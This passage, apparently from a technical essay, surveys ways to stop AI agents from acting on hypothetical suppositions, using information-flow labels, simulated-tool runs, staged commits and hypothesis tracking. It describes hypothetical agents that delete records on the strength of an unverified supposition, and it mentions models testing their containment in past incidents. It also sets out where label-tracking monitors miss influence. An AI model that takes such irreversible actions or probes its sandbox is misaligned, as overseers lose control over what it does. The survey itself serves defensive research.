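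These labels are cruder than the ones in Suppes's proofs, because they record what may have influenced a statement rather than what it logically depends on. "If the check has passed, deletion is safe" depends on no supposition, but the software would still label it, because the agent worked it out while reasoning under one. The call to the backup check has a label for the same reason. The tool's policy allows that call anyway, since running the check is harmless whatever prompted it.

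The label could also block unrelated work, such as emailing a progress report, because it spreads to everything the agent writes afterwards. One remedy is to answer the hypothetical question in a separate conversation. Garby and colleagues' language has a command for this called fork. It copies the conversation, lets the model reason in the copy, then restores the original and returns only the answer. Discarding the copy is like closing one of Jaśkowski's boxes, except that the answer keeps its label.

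### Labels that vanish or spread

Critics can object that labels will be lost when a language model rewrites what it reads. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". Software that looks for the project's name would label the first sentence as confidential and miss the last.

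A system can attach labels to messages and files and pass them on regardless of the wording, as FIDES does. But the labels may spread until every piece of data has every label, which makes them useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

A system that tracks the influence of data can both miss real influence and raise false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 40 cases of implicit control flow, where data affects which action an agent takes, and FIDES missed 23. FIDES also raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the data had no influence. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm, but the same researchers had assembled the test cases.

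The misses matter more for suppositions, which usually affect actions through implicit control flow. The supposition that the check has passed affects only whether the agent issues the command to delete the original, and doesn't appear in the command itself. Costa and colleagues chose not to track every such influence on confidential data, because doing so would block too many useful actions.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in CaMeL. Their example leaks an account balance, but the same gap could let a supposition cause a real action. A program might first set "keep the original" to "no", then change it to "yes" if the check did not pass. If the pass is only supposed, the program skips the change. CaMeL labels a variable only when a line that alters it runs, so the "no" stays unlabeled and the program deletes the original. Garby and colleagues' own language has machine-checked proofs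 that rule out such leaks, except for what someone can learn from whether a program finishes.

### Who may remove a label

The agent can finish the migration only if labels can sometimes be removed. Several designs from 2026 let the model propose a removal but not carry it out. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), trusted code checks the proposal and releases one narrow item, such as a file path or an approval number, for a stated use. In *SafeFlow* (2026), the model can cite evidence in its explanation, but the explanation cannot authorize a release.

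A person can also approve a release. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each approval to the exact content and destination, sets a deadline, and allows the agent to use it only once. Under such a rule, an administrator who approves deleting one server on Monday hasn't approved deleting another on Friday. But frequent requests tire people, who may start approving them without reading them.

Letting an important action rely on a marked yes-or-no answer would be dangerous here, because "passed: yes" is all an agent needs to delete the records. In security, FIDES can allow this for answers extracted from untrusted text, because a single bit has no room for malicious instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes softer labels that measure how much information an output carries about its source, and these would have the same weakness if the software ignored small amounts.

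According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), the field still needs principled rules for relaxing labels. The backup example is easy because a program's output can show whether the check passed. If the administrator had said "suppose the customers wouldn't mind losing a day of records", no log could confirm it, and a person would have to decide whether to clear the label.

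### Runs with simulated tools

A harness can also answer the administrator's question by letting the agent carry out the supposed action in a simulation. The harness copies the relevant state, or has a model imitate it, and starts a separate run that can reach only simulated tools. The agent may then delete the simulated original. Afterwards, the harness discards the copy and returns a report of what happened, labelled as hypothetical.

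Developers have used parts of this method for years. ToolEmu (2023) uses a language model to imitate the tools so that developers can look for unsafe behaviour. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes ToolEmu's 144 high-stakes test cases. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent revises its plan using imitated tool results before selecting a plan for real execution.

*DynaDrive-Bench* (2026) introduces SimAct, which makes such a rehearsal compulsory. An agent planning a day of driving in a simulated city must submit up to four plans before it sets out, and again after any deviation. The software simulates each plan to the end of the day on a forecast copy of the city, which contains only what the agent could know, and recommends the cheapest plan that works. The difference between the forecast and the real state also matters for suppositions. If the harness copied the customer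 records and marked the check as passed in the copy, the run would show what happens after a pass, but not whether the real check will pass.

The run can't delete anything real, but the agent that receives its report can. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a tool for trying actions on an exact clone of a game or robot environment. Real and simulated results went into the same history. With the tool available, average success fell for six of the nine models and rose slightly for two. Llama 4 Maverick used the tool in nearly every task and fell from 35% to 27%. The causes included misread simulations and endless replanning. The study shows that a perfect simulator doesn't ensure good use of its results, but it doesn't show how often a model mistook a simulated result for a real one, and the models it tested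 are now old.

The most serious objection is that a simulated tool may be connected to real systems, as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment shouldn't depend on whether a model tests its limits, and it now requires a specific justification for giving a test internet access.

The operating system can enforce the mark. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), each function has its own channel, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, decides which channels an agent can use. A run marked as hypothetical would have no channel to the real delete tool. People can still configure a kernel wrongly, so the harness should test the isolation before each run. For instance, it could try to reach an outside address and refuse to start the run if it succeeds. The harness should not rely on the model's account of its setting, which may be wrong.

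Simulated tools may also teach models to assume that nothing is real, mainly if developers train models on runs that use these tools. To counter this, developers could grade each action by whether it would be acceptable on a real system. They could also confine simulated tools to short, separate runs, so that nearly everything in the agent's main conversation is real. Nobody seems to have measured whether either precaution changes what models assume.

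### Staging, committing and undoing

A simulated run shows what an agent would do, but somebody then has to repeat the work for real. Staging avoids this by having the agent work on the actual task while the software holds its changes until a separate step, the commit, makes them final. In the simplest version, a dry run, the tool only lists what it would change.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a fuller version:

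1. The software applies local changes, including deletions, to a shadow copy. The agent sees the files as gone, while the originals stay in place.
2. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. The software checks all the changes together, including which earlier results led to them.
4. It commits everything it approves, or discards the shadow copy and cancels the outbox.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows of their own. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful act in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. In one case, a routine cleanup command would have deleted many files, all inside the folder the agent was allowed to use. Cordon discarded the staged deletion because its size exceeded a limit.

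Staging changes can add little delay. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a file system that creates an isolated branch in about a third of a millisecond, whether the folder holds 100 files or 10,000. Deleting a file inside a branch only adds a marker that hides it, so abandoning the branch restores the file. The system lets a branch commit its own changes when it succeeds, for example when its tests pass. In the backup example, that would be a mistake if the agent decided what counted as success, because an agent that believes the check has passed will also commit the deletion it requested.

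The commit therefore needs a condition that the agent can't supply. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) allows developers to attach such a condition, which could require the log to show a pass for this copy. This rule doesn't depend on labels, so it would also stop a deletion caused by an unmarked supposition in the model's chain of thought. It is simpler and safer than tracking labels for a few dangerous acts whose conditions are known in advance. Labels are more useful when nobody has thought of the right condition.

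Even a genuine validation pass can go out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) discusses a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated. Before the agent acts, a later validation may fail, or someone may only add an audit note. Either change gives the snapshot a new version number, so software that rejects any new version would block the action in both cases, although only the failed validation makes it unsafe. The commit step should instead check whether the snapshot is still validated.

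Rollback doesn't protect against acts that can't be undone. Atomix sorts acts by whether the software can reverse them. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the hotel reservation immediately, because it can cancel the reservation later, but holds the confirmation email until the commit. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have. This works only if developers classify each act correctly. If they listed the deletion of the original as reversible, Atomix would delete it immediately.

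Reversible acts can have lasting effects too. Other people may see a reservation before the software cancels it, and the cancellation may cost money. Wang and Zheng's file system doesn't undo anything sent over a network. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, notes that a rollback is less complete than claimed if it covers the database but not the caches, files or services the agent touched. If the agent deleted the customer records and another program then cancelled those customers' orders, restoring the records wouldn't reinstate the orders.

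### Designs built for hypotheses

CaMeL, FIDES and SPA come from computer security, and staging adapts database transactions. SimAct and MCP-Cosmos do use hypothetical runs, but to improve plans rather than to keep suppositions from causing real actions.

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a design built for suppositions, because it keeps an agent's hypotheses separate from its knowledge. It was tested in a simulated factory with hidden faults. A language model proposes a hypothesis, such as that a certain machine has the wrong settings, and lists the readings that would support it. The software marks the hypothesis confirmed if the current readings meet all its conditions, refuted if any reading contradicts them, and open otherwise. The agent needs a confirmed hypothesis to make a repair that rests on a diagnosis, but not to carry out an inspection.

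In the backup example, this would keep "the copy is intact" open until the check ran, so the agent could run the check but not delete the original. In factories of three sizes, OntoAct repaired 79% to 90% of the faults, compared with 64% to 67% for the best alternative, and made 70% to 91% fewer mistaken repairs. So separating hypotheses from knowledge needn't make an agent less useful, at least where sensors can settle most questions.

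But the language model still proposes the hypotheses, and a hypothesis with weak conditions would be too easy to confirm. OntoAct limits this by requiring a hypothesis based on a known pattern to keep all of that pattern's conditions. A hypothesis is also a guess about what is true, whereas an administrator may suppose something known to be false. OntoAct would mark that supposition as refuted. This would rightly prevent a repair based on it, but the agent would need somewhere else to work out what follows from the supposition.

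Two proposals involve recording assumptions more generally. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends attaching assumptions to the claims they support, so that people can withdraw the claims when circumstances change. Zhang proposes that agents list, in every answer, the assumptions they made in interpreting the request. Both proposals concern assumptions that an agent relies on as probably true, not suppositions.

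None of the experiments described here gave an agent an explicit supposition and then counted how often it led to a real act. Researchers could adapt Girrens and Wang's linked requests to test this. The first request would ask the agent to suppose that a check had passed, and a later one would ask it to finish the job. In half the cases the check would really have passed between the two requests, so a system that refused every deletion would score badly. A harder version would leave the supposition unmarked or let the model introduce it in its own reasoning. The software would then have to recognize the supposition itself, because nothing else would label it.
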